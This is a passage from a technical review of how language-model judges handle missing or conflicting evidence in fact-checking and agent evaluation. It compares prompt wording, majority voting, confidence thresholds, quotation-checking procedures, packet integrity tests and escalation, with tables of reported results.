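The simple instruction and the structured procedure both helped GPT-5 mini with black images. On a measure of how far its scores fell, where 1 means that every score fell as far as possible, it rose from 0.111 to 0.225 with the simple instruction and to 0.372 with the structured procedure. Neither prompt helped with blank questions, where the figure fell from 0.222 to 0.208 with the simple instruction and to 0.186 with the structured procedure. The structured procedure also made scores slightly less stable under harmless changes and weakened the judge's reaction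 to unrelated questions, from 0.995 to 0.852. For LLaVA-Critic, the structured procedure raised the black-image figure from 0.238 to 0.453, but the simple instruction that had helped GPT-5 mini lowered it to 0.172.

Wording also matters when evidence conflicts. Xu gave four judges the same claims with three descriptions of the same answer options. One was the detailed prompt described earlier. A shorter version kept that prompt's definition of "conflicting" and its instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to "refutes", but dropped the list of conditions and the worked examples. A neutral version only named each option and briefly explained it. The table shows how often the judges took a side on claims labelled "conflicting".

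| Judge | Detailed | Shorter | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 34% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 62% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 47% | 59% |

The two proprietary judges did about as well without the examples, so most of the prompt's benefit for them seems to have come from the definition and the instruction. The two open models needed the longer prompt.

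Xu concludes that the detailed prompt prevents one-sided verdicts without producing more false "conflicting" labels, but the paper's figures suggest that it does produce more. When the evidence pointed only one way, false "conflicting" labels were 2 to 15 percentage points more common under the detailed prompt than under the neutral one. GPT-5.6 Terra mislabeled 9% of these claims as "conflicting" under the detailed prompt and none under the neutral one.

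The detailed prompt is more useful when conflicting evidence is common. Xu's sample has 150 conflicting claims and 100 one-sided ones, whereas AVeriTeC's development set has 38 conflicting and 427 one-sided. If GPT-5.6 Terra behaved on the development set as it did on the sample, the detailed prompt would prevent about 13 one-sided verdicts and add about 38 false "conflicting" labels.

Xu's experiment also shows whether judges gave better verdicts when they first listed the evidence for and against a claim. The table compares their errors with and without this step, on about 150 conflicting claims and 100 one-sided ones. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

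| Judge | Took a side on conflicting claims | False "conflicting" on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 → 27 | 9 → 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 → 33 | 5 → 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 → 58 | 4 → 4 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 → 37 | 18 → 13 |

Only gpt-oss-120b clearly improved without a matching drawback. GPT-5.6 Terra answered "conflicting" more often in general, including when nothing conflicted, and Mistral Small 4 answered it slightly less often. Listing the evidence also requires an extra model call for each claim.

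None of this shows how wording affects verdicts when evidence is missing. A judge told not to ignore one of two passages can look for it in the packet, but an instruction about missing evidence requires the judge to notice that something isn't there. The closest result is from the test with internet standards, where a warning that the record had gaps restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges but also brought back false alarms.

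### Voting and confidence thresholds

A majority vote can remove random errors, but it can also outvote the one judge that detected a problem. This happened in 13 of the 27 one-sided verdicts that Xu examined from an older panel of three models. Xu therefore calculated what would have happened if the panel had taken a side only when none of its members answered "conflicting".

This rule reduced one-sided verdicts on the 150 conflicting claims from 28 to 15. It also reduced correct verdicts on 100 one-sided claims from 78 to 67, because a single mistaken member could block a correct verdict. A similar rule for missing evidence would require every member to find the packet sufficient, but Xu didn't test that version.

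A vote can also combine several readings by one model. Pavlíček and colleagues had the 9B Qwen judge read each full packet five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. Correct verdicts rose from 186 to 196 of 300, but the vote used about five times as many tokens. It didn't make the judge more cautious. The judge took a side on 212 claims, up from 203 with a single reading, and still got 33 of the 45 "not enough evidence" claims right. They did not run the vote on the stripped packets, so its effect there is unknown, but voting can't correct a misreading that the model repeats every time.

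A confidence threshold takes less work, because it uses a number the judge has already supplied. In the panel of three models, mean confidence was 0.902 for one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims and 0.933 for correct verdicts on one-sided claims. The difference is statistically clear but too small to separate the two groups well. Withholding verdicts with a mean confidence below 0.90 would have removed 12 of the 28 unwarranted verdicts, but also 13 of the 78 correct ones.

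Xu added a separate check, in which one of the panel's models broke the claim into parts and looked for mixed evidence on each. With this check and a slightly lower threshold, the panel gave 13 unwarranted verdicts instead of 16, and 64 correct ones instead of 65. This improvement could easily be due to chance, and at another pair of thresholds the combination did slightly worse than confidence alone.

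These results also come from cases where the evidence conflicted, and the confidence figures describe only one older panel. Confidence could work better when evidence is missing, because a judge that finds nothing relevant has little reason to be sure. It could also work worse, for example when the judge takes a line reading "in force" as proof. The trial doesn't show which is more likely.

### Requiring quotations that a program can check

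If a judge has to quote the passage behind its verdict, a program can check that the passage exists. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure based on this idea, which they call a Tribunal. One model, the advocate, proposes findings for or against the claim and quotes passages to support them. Another, the challenger, looks for counter-evidence without seeing the advocate's reply. A program checks every quotation against the packet. An auditor then reads the quotations without knowing which model proposed them or what they are supposed to show, and decides whether they support or refute the claim.

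The program accepts a finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposal and the finding meets further rules. If the accepted findings all point the same way, the program issues the verdict they support. If it accepts none, the procedure abstains.

The table compares two versions of the procedure with the single judges. One version used the 9B model in every role, and the other used the 27B model as the auditor.

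| Procedure | Took a side without the evidence, of 300 | Right with the evidence, of 300 | Model calls per claim, with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 43 | 186 | 1.1 |
| 27B judge | 21 | 156 | 1.1 |
| Multi-role, 9B throughout | 38 | 164 | 3.7 |
| Multi-role, 27B auditor | 25 | 153 | 3.7 |

The version that used the 9B model throughout took a side without the evidence almost as often as the 9B judge did, and the small difference could be chance. The 27B auditor clearly reduced how often this happened, but the 27B judge by itself took a side even less often and used less than a third as many calls.

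The auditors rejected most of the irrelevant material, but one accepted finding is enough for a verdict. They and the program accepted only 12% and 8% of the findings proposed from stripped packets, compared with about half of those from full packets.

The claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" shows how a genuine quotation can lead to a baseless verdict. One of the unrelated passages in its stripped packet read: "Question: Where was this statement released? Answer: A prank website called React 365". It shared only the number 365 with the claim, but the advocate and the challenger both quoted it as refuting the claim. The 9B auditor agreed, reasoning that the evidence identified the claim's source as a prank website. The quotation was in the packet and the readings matched, so the program issued the verdict "refuted".

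The wording of the passage helps explain the auditor's mistake. In the original dataset, "this statement" referred to another claim, but in the stripped packet it seemed to refer to the claim about vegans. A program that compares text can't detect this. The 27B auditor classified the passage as neither supporting nor refuting the claim, and the procedure abstained. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that passages state what they are about, which would probably have helped here, though they did not test it.

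The checks can also block good verdicts. With the full packet, the 9B and 27B judges both rejected the claim about tourism's share of Kenya's GDP. The version of the procedure with the 27B model in every role quoted the much lower figures in the packet, and its auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But one of the program's rules required the claim to include the period covered by a numerical comparison. The claim gave no period, so this version abstained, as did the other five in the study.

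Pavlíček and colleagues also tried using the procedure to correct the 9B judge, replacing the judge's verdict whenever the procedure reached one. This raised the number of right verdicts from 186 to 195 when the evidence was present, about the same gain as the vote of five. Without the evidence, 15 more claims received a decided verdict, because the procedure could decide claims on which the judge had abstained.

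The quotations may still help someone check the verdict. A reader who sees the passage about the prank website can reject the verdict in seconds, which is much harder if the judge returns only "refuted". But nobody has measured how often readers catch such errors.

### Checking the packet before the judge reads it

The remedies so far rely on the judge to handle incomplete evidence. Xia and colleagues, who studied the pipeline with the blank steps, propose finding the gap before the judge is involved. They describe four tests that each introduce a fault and check how the pipeline responds.

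| Planted fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| A message with no text whose only content is a structured tool call | The packet contains the call, with its name, arguments and position unchanged |
| A violation of each written requirement in turn | The checker responsible for that requirement reports a problem |
| A failed check, with packets from the failed run or an earlier one still in the folder | No later step passes those packets to the judge |
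| A change to a packet after the last check | The pipeline refuses to use the packet |

The test in the first row would have revealed the missing tool calls. All four tests can run without a live judge, because a small program can replace it and record the exact text it receives.

Each test also includes valid input that the check must accept, because a badly written check can reject good packets. In the customer-service runs, for instance, simulated customers could also call tools, and they made 40 of the 311 calls in the sample. A check that looked for calls only in the agent's messages wrongly reported that the results of all 40 had no matching call.

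Xia and colleagues then added three controls to their pipeline and tested them on 19 constructed faults. Stopping the pipeline whenever a step or a required check failed prevented 11 of the faults from reaching the stand-in for the judge. A check that the files were unchanged stopped 4 more, and requiring every tool result to have a matching call stopped another 3. The remaining fault was an outdated script that never ran, so it did no harm. Without the controls, 14 of the 18 stopped faults caused the stand-in to read an altered or outdated packet.

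This is a good result, but Xia and colleagues wrote the faults with knowledge of the code and developed the controls on the same 30 runs. They tried only two cases without a planted fault, both of which passed, so the rate of false alarms in normal use is unknown. They also found that the controls would miss a change to a packet's line endings if it happened before the program copied the packet for the judge. They plan to try the tests on independently written pipelines.

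When packet checks work, they restore the missing evidence, so the judge can give a supported verdict where a more cautious judge would abstain. But they work only if somebody knows what the packet should contain and the source has that material. The checks would accept all 35 AVeriTeC claims that annotators researched and could not settle, because those packets are complete. For such claims, the judge still has to recognise that the evidence isn't enough.

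### Fetching more evidence or passing the case on

A judge that can search may be able to find the missing evidence itself, and a survey by You and colleagues covers judges that use tools in this way. Xu points out that missing evidence is in principle easier to fix this way than conflicting evidence, because another search might find what was missing.

In a small trial before their main study, Pavlíček and colleagues gave a 9B judge passages retrieved from a store of archived web pages, and it was right on 50 of 100 claims. Letting it search the store once more and give a second verdict corrected no wrong verdicts and made no right ones wrong, but roughly doubled the number of tokens and nearly tripled the time per claim. The multi-role procedure, which could also search the store, was right on 47 claims and used about 20 times as many tokens as the single judge.

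Searching may still be useful despite this result. The judge was weak to begin with, since always answering "refuted" would have been right on 66 of those 100 claims. The passages may not have contained the answer, or the judge may have misread them. A judge that can look up an order in a shop's database has a much easier search, because the record is in a known place.

When a judge can't look at the final database, developers may try making its rubric stricter instead. The rubric Quinn and colleagues developed only slightly reduced the number of failed runs their judge passed. A better rubric can direct the judge to an error message in its packet, but it can't supply a record that is missing from the packet.

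Another remedy is to keep a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send the uncertain cases to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Like classifiers, these models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. They are fast, and the language models in the study cost 16 to 357 times as much.

Such a system mainly saved money. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge when the second stage used a fast, lower-priced language model. The gain was small because the judges made the same mistakes. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, against the 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models repeated the errors too.

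The study wasn't about missing evidence, but passing a case on is even less promising if the next judge receives the same incomplete evidence. The second judge has no better basis for a verdict, and if it agrees with the first, that may look like confirmation. It makes more sense to pass the case to a person or program with access to the source.

Rao and Callison-Burch cite Trust or Escalate, a method that offers a statistical guarantee of a chosen level of agreement with people. It sets its confidence threshold using a calibration set of cases with known human verdicts. Such guarantees usually assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If a file conversion starts to drop tool calls after calibration, this assumption fails, but the judge may remain just as confident.

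Even when the assumption holds, a guarantee about average agreement can hide poor verdicts on incomplete packets. Suppose 95% of the verdicts that a system accepts are on complete packets and agree with people 95% of the time, while the other 5% are on incomplete packets and agree 35% of the time. Overall agreement is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.92

The system would meet a 90% guarantee even though most of its verdicts on incomplete packets are wrong. It would also get credit for lucky guesses, because the guarantee covers only agreement, not whether the packet supports the verdict.

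### The price of caution

Caution can make a judge less accurate when the evidence is available, as it did with the two Qwen judges. Without the evidence, the 27B judge took a side on half as many claims as the 9B judge. But with the evidence, it was right on only 156 of 300 claims, while the 9B judge was right on 186. The 27B judge also answered "not enough information" on 59 of the 105 claims that annotators had labelled "supported".

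One of these claims was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge labeled the claim "supported" and called the missing names a minor gap. The 27B judge labeled it "not enough information" because nothing in the evidence connected the two men to the crime.

The 27B judge's answer is defensible, and arguably better, because the prompt required evidence for the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model applied the instructions more strictly than the annotators applied their own standard. They also developed the prompt with the 9B model, which may have favoured the smaller model. Some of the apparent drawback of caution therefore reflects a disagreement about how much evidence is enough.

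The cost also depends on how bad a wrong verdict is. With the evidence present, the 9B judge took a side correctly on 153 claims and incorrectly on 50, and the 27B judge did so on 118 and 28. If a right verdict earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong verdict loses c points, the scores are

9B judge: 153 − 50c

27B judge: 118 − 28c

The 27B judge scores higher if c is greater than 35/22, or about 1.6. It would therefore be the better choice where a wrong verdict does twice as much harm as a right one does good, even though the smaller judge is more accurate.

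But a judge that takes a side less often isn't necessarily better at recognising missing evidence. It may just require more support before it decides, whatever packet it receives. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds or lights, offers a way to separate the two. Suppose a judge forms some impression of how strongly a packet supports a verdict and takes a side when this impression exceeds a threshold. Its ability to tell full packets from stripped ones is then

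d′ = z(share decided with the evidence) − z(share decided without it)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge that tells the packets apart better has a higher d′. Raising the threshold lowers both shares but leaves d′ the same.

The 9B judge took a side on 203 of 300 full packets and 43 of 300 stripped ones, which gives a d′ of 1.52. The 27B judge took a side on 146 and 21, which gives 1.44. The two multi-role versions in the table score 1.28 and 1.37. If the 9B judge had raised its threshold until it took a side on only 146 full packets, the d′ formula predicts it would have taken a side on about 18 stripped ones. The 27B judge's 21 is no better, so its greater reluctance to take a side is enough to explain why it gave fewer unsupported verdicts.

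The calculation is approximate because it assumes that the judge's impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread, and because 90 of the 300 full packets contain evidence that doesn't clearly favour one side. But it supports Pavlíček and colleagues' conclusion from the raw counts that the models "moved along one scale from deciding often to deciding rarely".

The "N/A" option in Lee and colleagues' test had a different effect. GPT-5 mini declined to judge 87% of the items that had neither a question nor an image, and none of those with harmless changes. A general reluctance to judge would have raised both rates, so the judge must have distinguished the two situations. But items missing both the question and the image were an easy case, and when only the image was missing, it declined 9%.
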